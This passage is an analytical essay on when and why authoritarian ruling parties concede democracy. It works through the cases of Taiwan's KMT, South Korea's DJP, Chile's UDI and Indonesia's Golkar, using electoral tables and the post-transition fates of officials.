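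Some warnings are harder for rulers to dismiss than others. A poor result in a controlled election is the clearest because it measures votes, although the party may blame an unpopular leader. An economic shock is more ambiguous because rulers can blame foreign markets. Protests are harder to dismiss when several social classes join in and challenge the party's right to rule rather than a single policy. A foreign patron may also threaten to withdraw support.

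Slater and Wong call the period after such a warning the "bittersweet spot", when the party has passed its peak but is declining slowly. If the party waits until its popularity has collapsed, a free election will bring defeat and perhaps retribution, and it must then either accept this or resort to violence.

Their 2022 book, *From Development to Democracy*, extends the argument to twelve Asian countries and distinguishes two kinds of confidence. According to Hanelt's 2023 review, *victory confidence* is the rulers' expectation that they will thrive under democracy, and *stability confidence* is their expectation that the political order will hold. In *Dictating democratisation* (2023), Gammon explains that rulers have stability confidence when they have reduced poverty and repressed the left, because they then do not expect elections to bring an uncontrollable fight over wealth. Rulers who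 expect to win may still refuse to hold elections if they think the political order will collapse.

The invented dictator from the earlier example can show why one moment is the best time to leave. He values each outcome as before, and only the probabilities, also invented, change over time.

| Moment | Chance of surviving if he stays | Chance his party wins if he leaves | Chance of punishment if it loses | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
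|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of power | 95% | 80% | 10% | 85 | 47.6 |
| After a clear warning | 75% | 65% | 10% | 25 | 38.3 |
| In a crisis | 50% | 5% | 40% | −50 | −61.6 |

The ruler leaves only after the warning. At the height of his power, even a likely election victory is worth less than what he already has. In the crisis, leaving and fighting on are both bad options, but he fights on because the party can neither win nor protect him. If his chance of survival then drops below about 46 percent, leaving becomes the better choice again. Slater made a similar point in E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024), saying that a dictatorship that is losing strength may be moving further from democracy, because its leaders expect instant defeat and in some cases prosecution.

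### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's KMT is the clearest case. The economy grew an average of 8.8 percent a year between 1953 and 1986, and the party could also claim to have protected the island from communist China. Its dominance in controlled elections began to weaken in the early 1980s. Opponents founded the Democratic Progressive Party in 1986, despite a ban on new parties. President Chiang Ching-kuo let it operate and lifted martial law the following year.

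The KMT introduced competitive elections in stages, which let it see how much support it had at each step before risking more. Taiwan elected its whole legislature in 1992 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996, nine years after martial law ended. The KMT won 53 percent of the vote in the legislative election and 54 percent in the presidential election.

South Korea's rulers had much less reason for confidence. The DJP was the party of Chun Doo-hwan, a general who had seized power in 1979–80. It won only 35 percent of the vote in the 1985 legislative election, although the electoral rules gave it more than half the seats. After huge protests in June 1987, Roh Tae-woo, Chun's chosen successor, conceded a direct presidential election. Roh won it that December with 36.6 percent of the vote because the opposition split between Kim Young-sam, who took 28 percent, and Kim Dae-jung,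 who took 27 percent.

Four months later the DJP lost its majority in the legislature. In 1990 it merged with Kim Young-sam's party and a smaller one, and Kim won the presidency for the combined party in 1992. The party has since changed its name several times. Its presidential record and the KMT's look like this:

| Taiwan | KMT vote | Result | South Korea | DJP and its successors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
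| 1996 | 54.0% | Won | 1987 | 36.6% | Won |
| 2000 | 23.1% | Lost | 1992 | 42.0% | Won |
| 2004 | 49.9% | Lost | 1997 | 38.7% | Lost |
| 2008 | 58.4% | Won | 2002 | 46.6% | Lost |
| 2012 | 51.6% | Won | 2007 | 48.7% | Won |
| 2016 | 31.0% | Lost | 2012 | 51.6% | Won |
| 2020 | 38.6% | Lost | 2017 | 24.0% | Lost |
| 2024 | 33.5% | Lost | 2022 | 48.6% | Won |

In 2024 the KMT also became the largest party in Taiwan's legislature, with 52 of 113 seats. In South Korea, the DJP's successor, now called the People Power Party, won 108 of 300 seats that year, eight months before President Yoon Suk Yeol, a member of the party, declared martial law.

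Slater and Wong rank the KMT as the more successful of the two parties, and in the first decade it plainly was. But from 1987 to 2024 the South Korean party won five presidential elections to the KMT's three, and each party held the presidency for a little over half the period. The KMT was partly responsible for its defeat in 2000. James Soong, a senior figure who had left the party, ran as an independent and took 36.8 percent. Together, he and the KMT's candidate won nearly 60 percent, but the winner needed only 39 percent. Loxton lists the KMT among the parties that avoided a devastating schism, which seems too favorable given this split.

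South Korea fits the theory less well than Taiwan. In their 2012 article, Slater and Wong wrote that a ruling party is most likely to concede when it expects well over half the vote, helped by electoral districts drawn in its favour. The DJP had no reason to expect that, but it could expect its opponents to divide, and Hanelt summarises the book as arguing that conceding democracy helped to split them. This is still a form of victory confidence, but it rests more on the opposition's weakness than on the party's popularity.

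The party's success did not protect its founders either. It had brought in Kim Young-sam, a former dissident, to win elections, and he owed the old generals very little. While he was president, prosecutors put Chun and Roh on trial, and in 1996 a court convicted both of mutiny, treason and corruption. Kim pardoned them at the end of 1997.

Malaysia's ruling party, UMNO, refused to democratize. Slater and Wong think it reached the bittersweet spot in 1998, at the same time as Indonesia's Golkar, but Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad repressed the protest movement. Gammon describes how favourable electoral districts then hid the party's slow decline until it lost power in 2018, and its leader, Najib Razak, went to prison. By then UMNO had governed for another twenty years, longer than the KMT's first stretch in office after martial law ended. Refusing looks like much less of a mistake for rulers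 who care only about how long they govern than for those who care about how their rule ends.

Rulers also struggle to recognise the right moment to concede at the time, because a single bad result does not show whether they have passed their peak. Slater and Wong judged in 2012 that Singapore's People's Action Party was ideally placed to concede, because its vote had just slipped to 60 percent. The party did not concede, and its share rose to about 70 percent in 2015, fell to 61 percent in 2020 and recovered to nearly 66 percent in 2025.

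### Strength or weakness

Many scholars think rulers usually give way because they have to. Slater and Wong attribute this view to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites share power when they face a threat of revolution and cannot calm it with promises. In a classic study, Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter held that every transition begins with serious divisions inside the regime.

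Gammon also questions whether the Asian regimes reformed voluntarily or under pressure. Even in Taiwan and South Korea, he notes, sustained protest left the rulers to choose between reform and a crackdown that might have caused more unrest.

The two accounts overlap. Slater and Wong also think rulers need a serious warning before they concede, and they accept that popular uprisings can produce lasting democracies. Their argument requires only that some rulers concede from strength, even if most concede from weakness. The political scientist Michael Miller, whose statistical work covers many more countries, combines the two accounts. He concludes that leaders democratise when they "either are already weak in autocracy or believe they will be strong in democracy", as quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength*. The invented dictator likewise leaves either after the warning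 or when he is close to losing power, but not in between.

A party's victory after a transition is poor evidence for the strength account, because its leaders may have expected to lose and been lucky. Private polls, minutes of meetings and forecasts by party officials from before the transition would be better evidence of what the leaders knew at the time. Memoirs are less useful, since a ruler who was forced out has reason to claim he chose to go.

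It would also help to know whether the rulers could still have used force. Hanelt reports the book's claim that South Korea's leaders could have crushed the protests as they had done before. On 19 June 1987, Chun ordered the army to prepare to deploy, then cancelled the order within hours. The case supports the weakness account if he cancelled it because he doubted the army or feared the American reaction, and Slater and Wong's account if he did so because his advisers thought Roh could win an election.

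Comparing regimes under similar pressure would test the accounts more directly. If weakness drives concessions, rulers should concede more often as the threat grows, whatever their party's prospects, whereas if confidence drives them, rulers facing equal threats should concede more often where their party could win. China in 1989 supports the confidence account: Slater and Wong argue that the Communist Party cracked down because its economic record was too weak for it to risk elections. So do Thailand and Myanmar, where conservatives reversed political openings after finding that they could not compete. But these are a few cases from one region, and China's leaders also had an army willing to shoot, which may help explain the crackdown.

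The rules that rulers demand would be another clue to whether they expect their party to win. Rulers who expect it to win should be content with winner-takes-all elections, while those who expect it to lose should ask for proportional representation, vetoes and an amnesty.

### What to measure before leaving

In both accounts, the party's likely vote matters, and dictators often have poor information about it. Gammon observes that China's leaders, who hold no competitive elections and tolerate little independent civic life, now have few reliable signs of what the public thinks. A ruler considering a handover, or someone negotiating with him, should look at four things.

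- *Honest polling.* People who fear the government overstate their support for it, so an independent firm should run the survey and let respondents answer in secret. Before Nicaragua's 1990 election many published polls had the Sandinista president, Daniel Ortega, ahead. He lost by about 14 points.
- *Results in semi-free votes.* The party's share of the vote matters more than its seats, and the trend over several elections matters more than one result. In June 1989 Poland's communists let the opposition compete for 35 percent of the seats in the lower house and all 100 in the Senate. The opposition won every one of the former and 99 of the latter.
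- *The economic record.* This should cover the whole period of rule and the last two years separately, because a recession at the end can spoil the memory of decades of growth. It should also compare the country with its neighbours.
- *The state of the opposition.* Surveys should test the ruling party against a single opposition candidate as well as against several. They should also ask how people would vote if a senior figure left the ruling party and ran alone, as Soong did in Taiwan.

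## Founding a party before leaving: Chile's UDI

Chile's military regime had a party in place seven years before it gave up power, and had an unusually exact measure of its support. General Augusto Pinochet seized power in September 1973, and his regime killed or disappeared about 3,000 people. Some of his civilian supporters founded the Independent Democratic Union (UDI) in 1983. Pinochet handed the presidency to an elected opponent in March 1990, and by 2001 the UDI was the largest party in Chile.

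### Founders who had fallen out of favour

Pinochet did not found the UDI. *The Strategic Foundations of Authoritarian Successor Parties* (Deming, 2020), based on about 100 interviews with former officials and party leaders in Chile and Peru, traces the party to a purge. In 1982 Chile's banks began to fail and unemployment rose to 20 percent or more. National protests followed in May 1983, and Pinochet dismissed the people most closely linked to the policies the public blamed.

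The UDI's founders included the "Chicago Boys", free-market economists trained at the University of Chicago, and the *gremialistas*, a conservative Catholic movement that had begun among students opposed to the socialist president Salvador Allende. The *gremialista* leader, Jaime Guzmán, had been a close adviser to Pinochet and one of the main drafters of the 1980 constitution.

Guzmán and his followers now worried that Pinochet would go back to state control of the economy or abandon the constitution's eight-year timetable for a return to elected government. They founded the UDI largely to press him not to do either.

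Pinochet preferred other politicians, who gathered around his new interior minister, Sergio Onofre Jarpa. The UDI merged with two of their groups to form National Renewal (RN), then split off again in 1988 after a dispute over internal elections. RN kept most of the experienced candidates. Senate candidates had to be at least 40, and Guzmán was the only member of the UDI's founding circle old enough to run. One founder, Juan Antonio Coloma, told Deming that they had thought they wouldn't last a year.

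### The mayors and the shantytowns

The UDI had a following in poor neighbourhoods. In the mid-1980s Guzmán and a younger colleague, Pablo Longueira, organised in Santiago's shantytowns through a supposedly non-political service organisation. The regime also appointed the country's mayors, who controlled large municipal budgets and many jobs.

Francisco Bartolucci, the appointed mayor of Valparaíso from 1978 to 1987, told Deming that he paved streets when residents asked. He had no municipal council to stop him, and after the 1982 crisis he could spend money from two emergency jobs programmes. He then won a seat in Congress for the UDI. Ten of the party's 14 deputies elected in 1989 were former appointed mayors, and most of them won in districts they had governed. RN also ran former mayors, and 65 of the 120 lower-house candidates on the two parties' joint list had been mayors.

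Under democracy the UDI kept these followings by doing small favours. Successful candidates paid a family's electricity bill, handed out spectacles or supplied cakes for a neighbourhood bingo night. The party appealed to wealthier voters with its economic programme instead. In a country as unequal as Chile, a party that opposes redistribution needs some other way to attract poorer voters, because it cannot win elections with rich voters alone.

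### What the 1988 plebiscite measured

The constitution required a plebiscite in 1988 on whether Pinochet should rule for another eight years. To his surprise, he lost, with 44 percent of the valid vote. From the results, the regime's supporters could estimate how many votes they could hope for in each district, more than a year before the first free election.

In the presidential election of December 1989, Pinochet's former finance minister Hernán Büchi won 29 percent and a populist businessman, Francisco Javier Errázuriz, won 15 percent. Their combined share almost exactly matched the vote for Pinochet in the 1988 plebiscite. But the joint list of RN and the UDI won only 34 percent in the lower-house election, and the UDI's own share was about 10 percent.

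The UDI was a small party and probably did not persuade Pinochet to accept defeat in 1988. Its own leaders doubted that it would survive, and the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, publicly acknowledged the result before Pinochet did. The rules the regime had already written and the army's continued independence gave the outgoing rulers much better reasons to feel safe.

### Rules written for a large minority

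The regime put the 1980 constitution to a vote under a state of emergency, with heavy censorship and no organised opposition, and 67 percent approved it. It is one of the holdover constitutions in Albertus and Menaldo's comparison of how former dictators fared. Their later book, *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo 2018), describes its provisions in detail. The main protections, including an earlier amnesty and the electoral law of 1989, lasted for very different periods:

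| Protection | What it did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | Covered political crimes committed between 1973 and 1978 | Still law, but courts increasingly refused to apply it from the late 1990s |
| Independent commanders | The president needed the consent of a National Security Council to dismiss the heads of the armed forces; the commanders originally held four of its six votes | Until 2005 |
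| Unelected senators | Nine appointed members, plus former presidents for life | Until 2005 |
| Two-seat electoral system | Gave one of the two seats in a district to any runner-up with more than half the winner's vote | Until 2015 |
| Military income | Kept the budget from falling in real terms and gave the forces a tenth of state copper revenue | The copper money until a 2019 reform |
| High thresholds for amendments | Required three-fifths or two-thirds of both chambers, depending on the subject | Until 2022, when Congress lowered them to four-sevenths |

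Another clause shielded the regime's privatisations, which had enriched many insiders, from investigation.

After the plebiscite, the regime and the opposition negotiated a package of constitutional amendments, which voters approved in July 1989. The opposition got more elected senators and looser rules for some constitutional changes. In return, the armed forces got stronger legal protection for their promotions, retirement rules and budgets. Albertus and Menaldo think the regime controlled the terms throughout. But the opposition did gain something, because enlarging the Senate reduced the share of unelected senators from a planned 26 percent to 19 percent.

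In 1989 the opposition won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats and the right won 16. The nine senators appointed under Pinochet made up only 19 percent of the chamber, but they gave the right and its allies a majority of 25 to 22. No constitutional amendment could pass without some votes from that majority.

### How the two-seat system worked

Every district elected two members. Parties could form an alliance and run two candidates on a joint ticket, and each voter chose one candidate. Officials added up each ticket's votes before allocating the seats. The leading ticket won both seats only if it had more than twice as many votes as the runner-up. Otherwise the top two tickets won one seat each, which went to the more popular candidate on the ticket.

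If only two tickets run and they win 66.6 and 33.4 percent, each gets one seat, because half of 66.6 is 33.3, which is less than 33.4. At 66.8 to 33.2, the larger ticket gets both. A ticket could therefore win one seat with either 34 or 64 percent of the vote.

This suited a movement that had just won 44 percent of the vote. It would have lost almost everywhere in single-member districts, but it could expect to pass one-third in most of the country. Siavelis and Polga-Hecimovich obtained the planning documents, which they discuss in *Here's the Bias! A (Re-)Reassessment of the Chilean Electoral System* (2013). Officials had combined the municipal plebiscite results into 60 districts in three different ways and tested what would happen if the right gained or lost 5, 10 or 15 percent. They compared the maps by their "margin of security", the distance between the vote for Pinochet and 33.4 percent.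 One designer, who asked not to be named, said the military had told them to favour the right and "we would have been fools not to".

The plebiscite shaped the districts more than the basic idea of a two-member system. *Origins of the Chilean Binominal Election System* (Pastor, 2004) questions the common assumption that the system was a reaction to Pinochet's defeat, and a first version had been proposed as early as 1984. The regime blamed the old proportional system for the large number of parties before the coup, and two-member districts would also mean fewer parties.

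Guzmán owed his own seat to the doubling rule. In the 1989 Senate race in western Santiago, the opposition ran the Christian Democrat Andrés Zaldívar, who won 31.3 percent, and Ricardo Lagos, a future president, who won 30.6 percent. Guzmán won 17.2 percent, and his running mate, Miguel Otero of RN, won about 15 percent.

The opposition ticket therefore had 61.9 percent and the right's ticket about 32.5 percent. The opposition needed more than 65 percent to win both seats, so Zaldívar took one and Guzmán the other. Lagos lost despite receiving 399,408 votes to Guzmán's 224,302, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chilean Opposition Scores More Victories in Congressional Vote*. The opposition won both seats in only three of the 19 Senate districts and 11 of the 60 lower-house districts.

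### How much the system distorted results

Results like Guzmán's make the system look more lopsided than it was overall. The political scientist Cesar Zucco argued in 2007 that the evidence for a bias towards the right was weak, and that its designers could have chosen a system that helped the right more. The totals for the lower house give him some support:

| Election | Right: votes | Right: seats | Centre-left: votes | Centre-left: seats |
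|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 34.2% | 40.0% | 51.5% | 57.5% |
| 1993 | 36.7% | 41.7% | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| 1997 | 36.3% | 39.2% | 50.5% | 57.5% |
| 2001 | 44.3% | 47.5% | 47.9% | 51.7% |

The right gained between three and six points each time, but the centre-left gained more than the right in every year except 1993. Small parties paid for both. In 1997 the Communists won 6.9 percent of the vote and no seats. (Albertus and Menaldo give the right's 2001 vote as 39.1 percent, which makes its advantage that year look more than twice as large as it was.)

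Siavelis and Polga-Hecimovich reply that Zucco compares the system with alternatives that the regime would never have accepted, such as larger districts with room for more parties. They also argue that the designers meant to help the right under the conditions of 1989, whatever happened later, and the documents confirm that intent.

Studies disagree more about the effects. *Malapportionment and Ideological Bias in Chilean Electoral Districts* (2018) found that unequal district sizes favoured the right in the first elections but produced no such bias after 2000. *Coalition incentives and party bias in Chile* (Aleman, Calvo and Cabezas, 2021) modelled competition among several parties instead of comparing national totals, and found that the system created significant party bias.

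Even a small advantage in seats could be important to former rulers. The right needed 41 of the 120 seats in the lower house to block a two-thirds majority. It won 48 in 1989, while a strictly proportional result would have given it almost exactly 41. The electoral system let the right lose a few seats and still block such a majority, which matters more to people who fear prosecution than a few extra votes on ordinary laws.

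### Why the regime's supporters chose the UDI

The rules protected the right as a whole, and in 1990 RN was its stronger party. RN wanted to be a constructive opposition and negotiated with the new government, while the UDI refused almost every compromise. After the plebiscite, Longueira said nobody had the right to change "even one comma" of the constitution. On the first anniversary of the coup after the return to democracy, the UDI gave Pinochet a letter of thanks, as Loxton recalled in Democracy Paradox's *James Loxton Explains Why Authoritarian Successor Parties Succeed in Democracies*.

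The difference between the UDI and RN mattered most when the regime's supporters felt threatened. President Patricio Aylwin set up a truth commission in 1990, and one of Pinochet's closest aides, General Jorge Ballerino, contacted politicians on the right to make sure they would not cooperate. The UDI complied, while RN's leaders gave the commission their side of the story and later praised its report as balanced. RN also helped pass a tax increase that the UDI's deputies unanimously opposed.

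On 1 April 1991 members of a Marxist guerrilla group shot Guzmán dead. Days earlier he had spoken in the Senate against allowing pardons for people convicted of terrorism. Deming counted 22 other people linked to the dictatorship who had been targets of assassination attempts in the first year of democracy. Former ministers, generals and officials then joined the UDI in large numbers. One contemporary estimate was that 150 current and former appointed mayors joined within three months. Deming could confirm only about 60 from newspapers, which probably missed many in small towns.

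Büchi said he chose the UDI because RN had voted for higher taxes, labour reforms and pardons, all of which the UDI had opposed. Deming argues that the UDI had proved reliable when its loyalty seemed likely to lose it votes. Former officials had reason to prefer a party that had already taken risks to defend them. The murder alone could have produced widespread sympathy, but that would not explain why so many recruits complained about RN's voting record.

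Guzmán's death gave the UDI a martyr, and the party was well prepared to lose its founder. He had worried that it was becoming a vehicle for himself, so he had already stepped down as party president and promoted a successor. New members, including former ministers, had to spend a year as ordinary members before they could seek a leadership post, which made it harder for opportunists to take over.

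The UDI's loyalty attracted the old elite more quickly than it attracted voters. The party won only about 14 percent of the vote in 1997. It broke through with 25 percent in 2001, after Joaquín Lavín had almost won the presidency for the right. Lavín had campaigned on jobs, crime and everyday problems, and had kept his distance from Pinochet. Borges (2021), in *Authoritarian Inheritance, Political Conflict and Conservative Party Institutionalisation*, compared Chile with Brazil and argued that resources inherited from a dictatorship are not enough to build a lasting party. The UDI fits that view, since it took years to win a large share of the vote.

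### How the protections ended

During the 1990s Pinochet relied on the army, which he commanded until 1998, as well as his allies in Congress. In December 1990, when Congress began to investigate possible cheque fraud by his son, he ordered all soldiers to barracks, and in 1993 he posted armed troops outside the presidential palace. Congress had found strong evidence that Pinochet himself knew about the fraud. Deming writes that Pinochet's allies kept his name out of the final report, and that Ballerino was on the telephone to the committee while its members wrote it.

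In March 1998 Pinochet became a senator for life. That October, British police arrested him in London at Spain's request, over the torture of Spanish citizens. The UDI could only protest against the foreign warrant, and Cristián Labbé, a former Pinochet minister who was the UDI mayor of a wealthy part of Santiago, suspended rubbish collection at the Spanish embassy.

By the time Britain sent Pinochet home on health grounds in 2000, he had lost much of his power to intimidate. A Chilean court lifted his immunity within months. He gave up his Senate seat and avoided trial because of dementia until the courts reversed their position in 2004. He died in December 2006, aged 91, still facing several cases but never convicted. His protection had lasted for most of his remaining life, although he spent 16 months under arrest in Britain.

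The 2005 reforms removed the unelected senators and allowed the president to dismiss military commanders. The right could have blocked the reforms, but by then it had less to lose because the centre-left had won three presidential elections in a row. Centre-left presidents were filling some of the appointed seats, and the centre-left would soon control more. In exchange for giving up these seats, the right got stronger powers for Congress to investigate ministers. The first appointees to Chile's Senate served only eight years, so anyone designing such seats has to consider who will make the second round of appointments.

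Congress replaced the electoral system in 2015, after rejecting or abandoning more than 25 earlier attempts to do so. Chile now elects 155 deputies from 28 districts with three to eight seats each. The constitution is still in force, though heavily amended. Voters rejected a left-wing replacement in 2022 and a right-wing one in 2023.

### What happened to the officials

Albertus and Menaldo tracked 13 senior regime figures until 2015. Ballerino got the heaviest sentence, four years in prison for helping to hide Pinochet's money abroad. Labbé spent ten days in detention, and Santiago Sinclair, a former member of the ruling junta, spent one day. Five went into business, several of them at companies the regime had privatised. Pinochet, Sinclair and the former police chief Rodolfo Stange became senators, and Labbé was a mayor for 16 years. Three others retired, and one of them killed himself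 in 1994.

Most of these 13 held office at the end of the regime, so the list leaves out some of those most responsible for its early killings. Manuel Contreras, who ran the secret police until 1977, went to prison in 1995 for organising a murder in Washington, which the amnesty did not cover. By the time he died in 2015, his sentences totalled more than 500 years.

The courts also found a way around the amnesty, and the UDI could not stop them even while it had the votes to defend the law in Congress. If nobody had found a victim's body, judges could treat the disappearance as a kidnapping that was still going on and had therefore continued past the amnesty's 1978 cut-off date. The Supreme Court upheld a conviction on this basis in 2004, and Chilean courts have since convicted hundreds of former soldiers and secret police agents.

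Civilian ministers and the businesses close to them benefited most from the settlement. Senior commanders were largely safe for the first ten years. The officers who had carried out the repression had the weakest protection once the courts changed.

### Kast and the UDI

The UDI never won the presidency, but it governed as a partner of Sebastián Piñera, originally of RN, from 2010 to 2014 and from 2018 to 2022. IRGAC's *From Estallido to Far Right Restoration* describes it as the main party of the Chilean right for the past 40 years, but it has now lost that position to one of its former members.

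José Antonio Kast joined Guzmán's movement as a student and appeared in a television advertisement for Pinochet in 1988. He was a UDI deputy for 14 years before leaving the party in 2016, and he later founded the Republican Party. He lost the 2021 presidential runoff with 44 percent, the same share Pinochet had won in 1988. He ran again in 2025 on security, immigration and economic growth, beat the Communist Jeannette Jara with 58 percent in December, and took office in March 2026.

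Evelyn Matthei, the UDI's candidate and the daughter of the air force commander who acknowledged Pinochet's defeat, came fifth in the first round with about 12 percent of the vote. In the lower house, the UDI fell from 23 seats to 18, while the Republicans rose to 31. The Republican Party is not an authoritarian successor party under Loxton's criteria, because its founder held no senior post in the dictatorship and created it nearly 30 years after the transition.

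The UDI lost votes and seats to Kast, but its members regained some influence through him. In his first cabinet, the UDI politician Claudio Alvarado was interior minister, and two lawyers who had defended Pinochet were the ministers of defence and justice. By 2026 most of the people the party had set out to protect were dead or very old, but its economic programme and the constitution Guzmán helped to write had survived. Kast, now president, defended both and no longer needed the UDI.

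## Converting the ruling party: Indonesia's Golkar

The UDI's founders had to build a party from almost nothing, whereas Indonesia's old elite already had a huge electoral organisation, Golkar, and had to make it win votes without state support. General Suharto ruled Indonesia from the mid-1960s until May 1998, when protests during a financial crisis forced him out. Golkar has finished in the top three in every election since, and at the end of 2026 it is the largest party in the governing coalition.

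### Golkar under Suharto

Army officers set up Golkar, short for *golongan karya* ("functional groups"), in 1964 to coordinate anti-communist associations of workers, farmers, women and others. The regime then prepared it as Suharto's vehicle for the 1971 election (The Jakarta Post, 2016).

Under Suharto, Golkar was never legally a party. It relied on the armed forces, the civil service and associations. Officials were expected to win their districts for Golkar, while the two legal parties could not organise in the villages between elections. Golkar won between 62 and 75 percent of the vote in each of Suharto's six elections, including 74.5 percent in 1997.

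Suharto controlled Golkar through a board of patrons, which he chaired. Buehler and Nataatmadja (2020), in *Authoritarian Diasporas in Indonesia and the Philippines*, explain that he kept moving officers and officials between posts so that none of them could build a local following. He also stopped anyone from becoming too strong inside Golkar. As a result, the organisation had very few popular politicians of its own, even though it reached every part of the country.

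### Losing the state

Golkar's leaders helped push Suharto out. Its chairman, Harmoko, publicly asked him to resign on 18 May 1998, and two days later 14 ministers refused to join a new cabinet. Suharto resigned the next day. His vice-president, B.J. Habibie, took over and promised free elections.

In July 1998 Golkar's provincial branches elected a chairman for the first time. They chose Akbar Tandjung, one of the ministers who had deserted Suharto, over the retired general Edi Sudrajat by 17 votes to 10. Agence France-Presse's *Golkar elects state secretary as new leader* (1998) reported that Habibie's followers had feared Edi would try to remove the new president, and that the party had formally cut its last links with Suharto.

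Akbar replaced the board of patrons with an advisory body. That November he recalled 41 legislators, most of them former members of Suharto's cabinets, and said that younger people needed a chance (Harsono 1998). Removing them let Golkar campaign as a "new" party. Letting the branches choose the chairman probably did more to hold the party together, because local leaders now had a say that they would lose if they left.

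In early 1999 a legislature that Golkar still dominated passed laws allowing new parties and free elections, and halved the number of seats reserved for the armed forces. The government also barred civil servants from joining parties. The army, which had its own seats and businesses, declared itself neutral. The Jakarta Post (2019) cites the loss of the military and civil service blocs as a major cause of Golkar's collapse in the June election, when its share of the vote fell to 22.4 percent.

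Slater and Wong count Indonesia among the regimes that conceded democracy from a position of strength, although they call it their most controversial case. Habibie had good reasons to concede regardless of Golkar's strength. The economy shrank by about 13 percent in 1998, and students were still protesting. Golkar's organisation made free elections less frightening for its leaders, but they are unlikely to have expected to keep anything like their old share of the vote.

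Golkar did not keep Habibie in office either. In October 1999 the People's Consultative Assembly (MPR), which then chose the president, rejected his account of his time in office by 355 votes to 322. Some Golkar members voted against him, and he withdrew from the presidential race.

### Golkar's results since 1999

The last column of the table shows the combined votes of four newer parties founded or led by retired generals and former Golkar politicians: the Democratic Party, Hanura, Gerindra and NasDem.

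| Election | Golkar's vote | Golkar's seats | Place by votes | Four newer parties' vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 22.4% | 120 of 462 elected | 2nd | – |
| 2004 | 21.6% | 128 of 550 | 1st | 7.5% |
| 2009 | 14.4% | 106 of 560 | 2nd | 29.1% |
| 2014 | 14.7% | 91 of 560 | 2nd | 34.0% |
| 2019 | 12.3% | 85 of 575 | 3rd | 30.9% |
| 2024 | 15.3% | 102 of 580 | 2nd | 31.0% |

Many protesters in 1998 wanted Golkar disbanded. A former senior member later compared the party to a zombie, as the political scientist Dirk Tomsa recalled in *Bloodied but unbowed*. In his 2008 study of the party, *Party Politics and Democratization in Indonesia*, Tomsa argued that Golkar survived because it was better organised than its rivals. It had branches and experienced local politicians across the outer islands, where new parties had neither. These islands also had more seats per person than Java, so in 1999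 Golkar won 26 percent of the elected seats with 22 percent of the vote.

Golkar came first in 2004 with a slightly smaller share of the vote than in 1999, because the share for Megawati Sukarnoputri's Indonesian Democratic Party of Struggle (PDI-P) had fallen by almost half. In 2009, Golkar's share fell by about seven percentage points, while Gerindra and Hanura, both contesting their first election, took about eight points between them. Some of their voters surely came from other parties, but members of the old elite were by then competing against each other.

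### In government without the presidency

Slater and Wong wrote in 2012 that Golkar had been central to every coalition government since 1999. That is still roughly true, although the party sometimes joined late. Its candidate lost in 2004, and it backed the losing side in 2014, but each time it began supporting the winner within about two years.

Golkar has never won a direct presidential election. Wiranto, Suharto's last armed forces commander, was its candidate in 2004 and came third with 22 percent. Jusuf Kalla, its chairman, came third in 2009 with 12 percent. The party has not run a candidate of its own since. In *Bahlil*, Nugraha (2026) reported that the current chairman, Bahlil Lahadalia, said no Golkar chairman had ever become president and that the party did not exist just for that purpose.

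Suharto's precautions against rivals help to explain this, because direct elections reward well-known individuals and his precautions had left Golkar without any. Popular politicians could also run with another party's candidate. In 2004 Kalla, then a Golkar politician whom the party had not nominated, became vice-president on the ticket of Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, a retired general from the much smaller Democratic Party.

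Golkar then made Kalla its chairman because its elite was convinced that he would open up access to power and government resources, according to Subianto (2009). It has often chosen its leaders for similar reasons, rather than to prepare them to run against a president. In *Golkar's old story* (2017), The Jakarta Post linked the choice of Airlangga Hartarto to his closeness to President Joko Widodo (Jokowi). In *Golkar's art of survival* (2024), the newspaper expected Bahlil to seek the post as Jokowi's proxy, and he won it that August.

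Presidents have wanted Golkar's support for two reasons. They need the legislature to pass laws, and they saw a hostile assembly remove President Abdurrahman Wahid in 2001. From 2009 to 2024, a presidential candidate also needed the backing of parties with 20 percent of the seats or 25 percent of the vote, which made a party with 15 percent a valuable partner.

In return, Golkar gets ministries, which bring contracts, jobs and influence over regulation. In October 2026, President Prabowo Subianto made Bahlil a coordinating minister and let him keep the energy and mining ministry (Lai 2026, *Reshuffle shores up coalition support for 2029*).

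Protection from the courts is less certain. A court sentenced Akbar to three years for corruption in 2002, but he remained speaker of parliament while he appealed, and the Supreme Court cleared him in 2004. Setya Novanto, who had been both party chairman and speaker, was sentenced to 15 years in 2018 over a scheme to steal money from the national identity card project. Golkar had replaced him as chairman within weeks of his arrest.

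The government has power over the party as well. When Golkar split into two factions after the 2014 election, Jokowi's justice minister recognised the one friendlier to the president. The party reunited in 2016 and joined the government. Golkar's place in coalitions therefore protects politicians who are useful to the current president, and these are not necessarily the people who ran the dictatorship.

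### When the old elite scatters

Loxton and Power use the term *authoritarian diaspora* for former officials who spread across several parties, or run as independents, around the time of a transition or afterwards. They expect officials to scatter when staying loyal to the old party would hurt them more than leaving it, and they suggest six factors that influence that choice.

Officials can leave the party earlier if the dictatorship allowed some real opposition, because they can join it. They have more reason to leave if the regime governed badly, ended in a crisis, or had factions that already disliked one another. They are better able to leave if they have something to take with them, such as a family name, a fortune or a local following. Leaving is also easier if the law makes it simple to found a party or run for office without one.

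Golkar's crisis and open infighting in 1998 made a breakup seem likely. To check whether the party did break up, Buehler and Nataatmadja tracked the 864 members of the last assembly under Suharto who belonged to Golkar, the armed forces' bloc or other groups tied to the regime. They compared this group with the 112 members of the last Philippine legislature under Ferdinand Marcos who came from his party, the KBL.

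| | Indonesia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Back in the legislature after the first free election | 6.8% (1999) | 18.8% (1987) |
| After the second | 8.7% (2004) | 17.0% (1992) |
| Former members of the ruling party who returned under another label, second election | 0.8% | 17.0% |

Most survivors in Indonesia stayed with Golkar, and only about seven of its former members had won a seat for another party by 2004. In the Philippines, by contrast, everyone who returned in 1992 had left the KBL.

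Buehler and Nataatmadja attribute the difference to what the politicians owned. Many Filipino legislators came from landowning families whose tenants and workers voted for them regardless of party. Indonesian legislators had usually depended on state money and on posts far from home, so most had little to take with them. Indonesian law also banned independent candidates for the legislature and required a new party to have branches in half the provinces and in half the districts of each of those provinces. In most later elections, over 80 percent of the old members had dropped out before the vote.

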